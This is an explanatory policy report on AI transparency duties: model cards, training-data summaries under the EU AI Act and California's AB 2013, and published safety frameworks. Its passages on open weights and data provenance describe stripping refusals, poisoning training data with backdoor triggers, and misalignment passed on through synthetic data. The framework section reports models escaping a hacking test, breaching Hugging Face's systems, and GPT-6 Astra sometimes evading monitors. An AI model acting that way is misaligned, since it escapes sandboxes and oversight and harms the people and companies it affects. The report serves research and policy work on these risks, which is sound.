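The missing compute figure weakens SB 53. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't require the transparency report to state how many were used. If a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was below the threshold.

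*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed a fixed format to make such omissions obvious. Of the 100 facts it wanted developers to report, 57 appeared in none of six major government policies, including the EU AI Act. The proposal drew on the experience of social media companies, which had reported on their moderation and on government requests since 2010. Those companies chose what to include, so they could report only what made them look good, and they calculated their figures in different ways. The number of new voluntary reports then fell steeply after 2021. AI companies have not adopted a common format either. For the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, seven companies submitted reports on their models, and the Index's team had to prepare six more, including those on Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

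### Published rules of behaviour

When a model does something strange, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer intended it. A published specification of how the model should behave helps them find out. OpenAI first published its specification, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and released a much longer version in January 2026. Both documents set out what the model should refuse and whose instructions it should follow when those of the developer, a business customer and a user conflict.

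GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows the value of a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which already ruled out sycophancy. Critics could therefore point out that the update violated the company's own standard, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users could only guess whether this was policy. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and began publishing its system prompts so that people could check them.

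The same reasoning applies to much more dangerous behaviour. A company, or a small group inside it, could train a model to favour their interests or secretly obey them. If the public rules forbid this, an employee who discovers it has clear evidence of a breach, and the company cannot dismiss it as a product decision. In a 2024 essay for *Time*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, later a White House adviser on AI, asked companies to publish these specifications, although the two disagree about much else in AI policy.

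A specification is only evidence of what a developer intends. Training may fail to produce the intended behaviour, and a company could train on unpublished instructions. A specification may also not cover all of a developer's models. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A specialised or internal model might have the fewest restrictions, so a developer should at least disclose which models its published rules don't cover. SB 53 requires only a statement of intended uses. The safety chapter of the European code goes further and has developers of the most capable models describe the models' intended behaviour to the AI Office.

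### What companies withheld, delayed or skipped

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early experiment in disclosing a model gradually. In February the company described how the model worked but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This gave researchers time to look for harm at each stage, but only for a few months, because two computer science graduates announced their own copy of the full model in August.

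A year later, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the architecture in detail and the training compute. In March 2023, the company published a system card for GPT-4 but withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method. The GPT-4 technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

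These reasons justify some omissions better than others. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help someone plan an attack. Details of the training method could help rivals build equally capable models sooner, which is a safety concern if, as Bostrom argued, a closer race leaves the leader less time for precautions. But a company protecting its commercial advantage would withhold the same details, so outsiders cannot tell from the omissions which reason mattered more.

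In 2025 developers began to publish the cards late. Google went weeks without publishing one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, explaining that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Transformer points out that in the meantime nobody outside Google knew whether it had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and explained that it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until August.

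Google and OpenAI both relied on labels that a company can choose for itself. Calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous when millions of people can use it. The defence of GPT-4.1 was better, since a model weaker than those already on the market may add little risk, but readers needed at least a short document to check that claim.

Since January 2026, California law has required a frontier developer to publish its report by the day of deployment, and neither label exempts it. The law applies based on the amount of compute, whatever the company calls the model. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.1's compute, so outsiders cannot determine whether the law would have covered it.

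Even the identity of a model's maker can still be in doubt. *Mystery AI model sparks debate over transparency and ethics* (Lamari, 2026) describes a debate in August 2026, set off by a "mystery" AI model, that included calls for clear information about who owns such models and how they are developed. A frontier developer that deployed a model anonymously would violate the first two items on California's list, which seem almost too obvious to legislate for: a website and a way to make contact.

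### Open weights

A developer can disclose the most about the model itself by publishing its weights. The files show the model's exact size and architecture, which system cards now tend to omit, but lack most of what a good card contains.

With a model's weights, outsiders can examine its internal computations, repeat each other's experiments on a copy that never changes, and train the model further to find out what a determined attacker could make it do. They cannot do these things through a company's website, and with the weights they don't need the developer's permission. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Chinese models from DeepSeek using the published weights. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

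The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the release is permanent. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs on its own servers, it can correct the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can only ask them to delete their copies. In 2023, for example, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Copies stayed in circulation despite Meta's requests to remove them.

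Anyone who has the weights can also remove most safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this cheaply. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so in 2023 with the largest Llama 2 chat model, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one identifiable pattern in the internal computations. Suppressing that pattern largely stopped the models from refusing, without any retraining.

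Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, to make Fable safe enough for general use. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

It is harder to add knowledge that a model never learned. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The filtering withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such texts and did not damage unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the right documents. It is also less useful for cybersecurity, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

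Supporters of open weights argue that critics often fail to measure marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this as the relevant measure in 2024 and found that most studies of misuse had not used it. Open weights also let universities and small companies do work that would otherwise depend on the goodwill of a few firms, and no firm can withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

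The concept of marginal risk is sound, but it does not always favour release. Releasing a model no better than those already available adds close to zero risk and has substantial benefits for research. The added risk is large for the first open model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because closed models with the same ability have classifiers, account bans and staff watching for misuse. A developer can test which case applies before it publishes a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability and added little to what existing open models could do. Such a test is far more informative than a refusal rate, because users can remove the safeguard that a refusal rate measures.

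The margin for error is smaller in late 2026 than it was in 2019. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open weights, and that researchers see this as closing the capability gap with the United States. When open models follow closely behind closed ones, a dangerous ability reported in a closed model may soon appear in a model anyone can download. A company that withholds its own weights therefore protects the public only for a while, but governments and software makers can use that time to prepare if the company reports the ability promptly.

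Limited access, like that which Anthropic gave its partners to Mythos Preview, is easier to reverse than the release of open weights. Anthropic still takes this approach with its latest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cyber defence or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can revoke that access if something goes wrong, but the organisations cannot inspect the weights.

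### Which facts bear on catastrophic risk

Most of the facts on the official lists are useful to customers. A business needs to know which languages a model supports, what hardware it requires and what the licence permits. The European form covers this well, but none of it would change anyone's estimate of the chance of a disaster.

A model's exact size, detailed architecture and training methods mainly interest competitors, but they also have some value for safety. For instance, the size determines how many computers someone would need to run a stolen copy, which a regulator or outside assessor may want to know. The public can do very little with these details, so confidential disclosure is enough.

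Compute should be treated differently because publishing a model's training compute to the nearest power of ten would let outsiders see roughly which laws apply to the model and how quickly the largest training runs are growing, while giving rivals little information they could not estimate. European companies and others covered by the Act already have to prepare this rounded figure for national authorities. For a model close to 10^26, the developer would also need to state whether it is above that threshold.

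The facts that matter most for catastrophic risk are about how the developer controls the model. People outside the company need to know whether the released version is the one it tested, which safeguards protect each version, who can get a version with fewer safeguards, whether the weights are or will be public, and whether staff are already using a stronger model. A developer can answer all of these questions in a page without helping an attacker or revealing its methods to a rival. Only some of these facts appear on either official list.

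Whether a model does most of its reasoning in text that people can read belongs with these facts. Developers currently detect some bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. That safeguard would largely disappear if a new design let the model do most of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. A developer could make this change and, in the 20 words the form suggests, still truthfully describe the model to the AI Office as a transformer, the standard design for language models.

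## Where the training data came from

Even someone with a model's weights can recover only fragments of the text it learned from, so outsiders depend on the developer for information about the training data. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the topics companies disclose least about.

Data provenance includes more than the source. Suppose a developer collects a page from a virology forum. An outsider might ask which site it came from, whether the owner permitted the copying, why the developer kept this page and discarded others, and whether the developer cut or relabelled anything. They might also ask whether a person wrote the page, because developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which other models generate.

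### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed a standard record of such facts. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet that describes how it performs and how to use it. A dataset's makers would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. For instance, they should disclose who paid for the work, whether the people in the data consented, and whether the uncleaned original still exists. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because they wanted the questions to make the dataset's creators think.

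A datasheet works best for one dataset with one maker. A frontier developer mixes web pages, licensed archives, computer code, users' conversations and synthetic data, and its staff can read only a tiny fraction of the combined data. Even a good datasheet for every source would not show how much of each the developer used. The laws now in force require a much shorter summary of the data as a whole.

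### The European summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content by the day it enters the EU market. This includes providers of free and open-source models, although they are exempt from most of the documentation form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary, normally every six months.

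| Part of the data | What the summary must include | What the company can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All data together | Types, such as text or images; size, in one of three ranges; languages; latest collection date | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data of its type | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and its types | Names of the sellers and datasets |
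| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Pages the company collected online | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect pages), dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| Users' data | Whether the company used it, and from which products | Amount and content |
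| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market; some information about other models | Amount and content |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description in prose | Any fixed level of detail |
| Processing | How the company respects owners' refusals and removes illegal content | How it selected lawful data |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top range covers anything larger. Readers could already guess that the answer for a frontier model will usually be "more than 10 trillion", since Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

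The omission in the last row is more serious for safety. The template mentions illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but a published paper on how a virus spreads doesn't fall into either category. The template explicitly excludes data selection practices from this part, so a developer could remove every paper on dangerous viruses, or keep them all, and fill in the form the same way.

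For months, hardly any large company published a summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They graded the five documents they found against 242 checks. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, and a Microsoft document on its Phi-4 model scored lowest. In response to a question about public datasets, Microsoft stated that it follows the laws on personal information.

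Far more summaries have appeared since the EU gained the power to enforce the rule in August, but most are still poor. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of the same research, lists 80 summaries as of December 2026 and another 46 models that appear to need one. It gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most companies that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not specify which edition.

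The AI Office can fine a company and order it to correct its summary, but the European Commission says the office will not check whether particular works were in the data. A false summary that looks complete could therefore go unnoticed.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It appears in the California Civil Code as *Civil Code section 3111* and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, whatever the size of the developer. The only exemptions are for certain security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve points:

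- their sources or owners;
- how they serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a range;
- the types of data points;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why;
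- when somebody collected them;
- when the developer first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The California law covers more products than the European one but is less specific. It doesn't require developers to list the websites they took data from or name the models that wrote their synthetic data. Developers must, however, explain why they cleaned their data, which could reveal that a company removes dangerous material. An early version of the bill required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced this with a high-level summary because they recognised that a developer's selection of data might itself be proprietary.

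Companies have used the latitude that phrase gives them. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston summarises Anthropic's account of its sources as the internet plus data people sell to it. The company gave the amount as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified the whole document as AI-generated. If that is correct, Anthropic did what Gebru and colleagues had warned against. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers, since those of OpenAI and xAI are similarly vague and shorter.

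xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. It also argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

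xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that there was still no decision ten days later, so the duty remains in force. xAI told the court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Both arguments have some force, but California's also explains why the disclosures are so uninformative. If a summary is general enough to give away no secrets, it may not reveal much else.

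### Duties written for other purposes

Legislators wrote these duties mainly to address copyright, privacy and bias. The European Commission says its requirements are meant to let rightsholders, and people whose data companies use, enforce their rights. They are also meant to help businesses check that data is diverse, support research, and keep markets competitive. California defends its law as a way to compare products and trace their biases. Apart from the reference to terrorist content in the European form, neither form has a question about material that could help someone kill many people. Johnston criticises AB 2013 for requiring companies to disclose when they began using datasets, but not whether the datasets contain information about biological weapons or questions from the tests used to evaluate models, or what steps the companies take to filter such material out.

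These aims are legitimate, and a summary can serve them well without showing how dangerous a model is. But some facts about training data do matter for catastrophic risk, and researchers have measured how much.

### What a developer removes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) shows how much a developer can achieve by removing texts about dangerous biology from training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing words on a list, then used a classifier to assess the flagged documents. This added less than 1% to the computation required. On questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing. They also resisted retraining on dangerous texts more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

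Results from Moonshot, a Chinese company, fit the earlier point that filtering is less useful against hacking. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The number of failed tasks doubled, but the model still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

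The most useful information about Moonshot's and O'Brien's filters is a comparison of test scores with and without the filter, which neither the European nor the Californian summary requires. Without that comparison, a reader might have concluded from Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material that the model was harmless, or dismissed O'Brien's filter as crude because it used a word list.

### What somebody else adds

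Developers collect much of their data from websites that anyone can edit, so an attacker can plant text there, for example to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports tests of this attack on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues added documents to the training data that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. People had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made the largest models the hardest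 to poison.

For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A summary that names only datasets above 3% of the public total would not reveal it. The experiment was limited because the backdoor only produced harmless gibberish, the models were small by current standards, and a developer's later training might remove a backdoor. But an attacker who could make a model help with a weapon, or sabotage its developer's safety research, would have a much stronger motive to plant a backdoor than a researcher testing one that produces gibberish.

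Screening training data is an incomplete defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned. Claude could repeatedly test its data against a safety screen, and with enough attempts it produced data that passed and still misaligned the model, mostly through fiction and role-play. A real attacker would seldom get so many attempts unless the developer had published its screen.

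### What a model inherits from other models

Synthetic data can carry a problem that is invisible in its content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, which contained no mention of any animal. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers was misaligned. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from well-behaved models.

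The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. If they start from the same weights, training one to imitate any output of the other also moves its weights towards the other's, including those that produce the hidden trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step.

A developer often uses its own earlier or larger models to write data for a new one, so the old and new models may well have a common ancestor. An outsider needs to know which models wrote the data, whether they share an ancestor with the new model, and how they did in tests for misalignment. Reading the data would not help much. The European template covers part of this by requiring developers to name any models on the market that produced synthetic data. The Commission included this requirement partly so that companies could find out whether others had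 trained on their models' output. The requirement also has some incidental value for safety, but it is weakest for a developer's unreleased models, where a vague description can be enough.

### How disclosing provenance can cause harm

An attacker can use a list of sources to find where to plant data. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some image collections consist of a public list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures, and some of the domains on these lists had expired. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections.

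An attacker learns almost nothing from the names of the biggest websites, because anyone can guess that developers collect text from Wikipedia. Long lists are riskier. If a developer had collected pages from 10 million domains, the European list of the top 10% would contain a million domains, and some of them might be for sale. The developer can reduce the danger by checking whether a site has changed owners before collecting from it again.

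Publishing the details of a filter is more dangerous than publishing the names of websites. A list of the documents a developer removed would show someone who wanted to build a weapon what to read, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. A published classifier would help the same person find more, and would let someone who wanted to poison the training data practise against it, as Claude did in Anthropic's experiment. The developer can avoid both problems by instead disclosing the subjects it filtered, the share of documents it removed and the effect on test scores, none of which would help an attacker much.

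Lawsuits discourage disclosure even when it would be safe. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A company that names such a source in a public summary gives the next plaintiff evidence, but if it writes "publicly available data" instead, it risks only a poor grade or an uncertain fine. Johnston notes that Anthropic's California disclosure omits the pirated collections already exposed in litigation. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that the European summaries mentioned no data source then involved in a lawsuit over AI training.

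This silence can also hide facts that matter for safety. If a developer describes its training data too vaguely for a publisher to detect a pirated library, a biosecurity expert may also be unable to tell whether the data includes a collection of virology papers. Legislators could reduce the problem by asking about dangerous material on a separate form, which developers could answer without naming any copyrighted work.

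### What a regulator or auditor could learn in confidence

Developers could reduce these hazards by showing a regulator or auditor what the public cannot see. Poisoners and rivals would then learn nothing, and the developer would have less reason to be vague. The EU already has part of such a system. The AI Office can request a description of how a developer selected and filtered its data, which the public summary leaves out. Signatories of the European code's safety chapter must also describe their safeguards to the office, and the chapter lists filtering training data as an example. Since August, the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

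The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra ones, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests reportedly sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned internal security, including how the companies test models for cybersecurity risks (Mondaq, 2026). The reports do not show that the office has asked what the companies removed from their training data. The office also enforces the AI Act's copyright duties, so a developer worried about copyright may be almost as guarded with it as with the public. An outside assessor without that role might get franker answers, but could not require developers to give them.

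Even with confidential access, an auditor could not read all the data. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 80,000 years to finish the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 was trained on. A random sample would probably miss a small number of poisoned documents. If an average document has about 1,000 tokens, the largest models in Souly's experiment were trained on roughly 260 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones, and might not recognise it.

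An auditor would learn more by testing the developer's methods. To measure how much a filter misses, the auditor could add known dangerous documents to the data before filtering and count how many get through. The developer could train small models with and without a suspicious dataset and let the auditor compare them. It could also keep a searchable archive of everything it trained on. If someone discovered a backdoor a year after release, investigators could search the archive for the trigger phrase and find out where it came from. Neither the European summary nor AB 2013 requires a developer to keep the data itself.

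### Which facts would help a safety reviewer

| What a reviewer needs to know | European public summary | AB 2013 | European documentation form (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous subjects the developer filtered out, and how well the filter worked | No | Whether it cleaned the data, and why | General description of filtering, with no required test of it |
| Who could have inserted text, and how the developer checks for tampering | Some sources, but no checks for tampering | Sources or owners, in general terms | Sources and selection, with no specific question about tampering |
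| Which models wrote training data, their ancestry and their test results | Names of models on the market, and limited information about others | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Types and sources of data, with no test results |
| Whether the data included questions from the developer's own safety tests | No | No | No specific question |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions can get a misleading score. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

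No current duty gives the public a satisfactory answer to any of the four questions. The AI Office could get much of the first answer by combining the documentation form with the safety chapter and asking how well the filter had worked. For the other three, it would have to request information that the standard forms don't cover. California has less information to start from, since AB 2013 requires only a public summary and SB 53's transparency report has no item for training data.

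Developers could publish several of the answers now at little risk. Moonshot's disclosure is a useful precedent because it included what the company had removed and how well the model could still hack. A frontier developer could do the same for biology and also name the models that generated its synthetic data. It should give the details of its filters and its defences against poisoning only to an auditor, who can test whether they work.

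## Safety frameworks: rules a company publishes in advance

A safety framework commits a developer to precautions it may have to take later, unlike model cards and data summaries, which describe work already done. It helps to write the rules early, before the developer knows which product they will delay.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is far above California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently qualify: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI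 studies five others but has not yet set thresholds for them. These include long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without human direction) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests).

Each tracked capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, such as by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as bad as the worst known ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

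The decision then goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test they have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It can decide that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.
3. If the model has reached it, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, and how well they work.
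4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board, one of whose committees oversees the process, can reverse the decision.

The scores inform the second step but don't decide it, because the group uses "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, so only the board can stop a chief executive who is determined to release a model. The process also depends on the staff who do the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

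OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and changes it in much the same way, with the group recommending and the leadership deciding. One clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

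### One threshold, from wording to release

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

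On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while many other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, after other models escaped a hacking test in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

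OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking tasks (91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor), restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that could stop it mid-task. The company judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released the model on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), it conceded that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try.

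Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". A literal reader would expect all development to stop until the company had set the Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the stricter controls were the standard, and that it paused whatever fell short of them. Its announcements describe the safeguards it built but give no general standard that an outsider could check them against. The expected update to the framework had not come first, either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August that the company was only then rewriting it.

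The threshold still had effects. It delayed a flagship product, and OpenAI disclosed the danger almost four weeks before release. The company also accepted monitoring as a safeguard, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### From the first policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that had promised a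 framework but not published one, and they faced no penalty.

California made the promise compulsory for large frontier developers. Under SB 53, each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them;
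- applying mitigations when the tests call for them;
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its own staff follow these processes;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round human oversight.

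The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies, though the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The statute sets hardly any minimum requirements for the framework's content. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement to address outside assessors by explaining that it decides case by case whether to use them.

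The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice is more demanding. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do, with at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. They must describe the safeguards each tier will require, estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and assign responsibility for managing the risks. They may continue to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. All signatories must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

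However, companies give the full European framework only to the AI Office, within five business days of confirming it. They publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California requires much less content in a framework than the EU does, but everyone can read it.

### How the frameworks compare

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and a test that doesn't do this can miss a danger.

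In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the same companies more severely. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and marked down phrases such as "we may consider".

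| Company | SaferAI's score | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | Yes |
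| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the weakness comes from companies' choices rather than the difficulty of the subject. Most companies did fairly well on rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model. But nine scored zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

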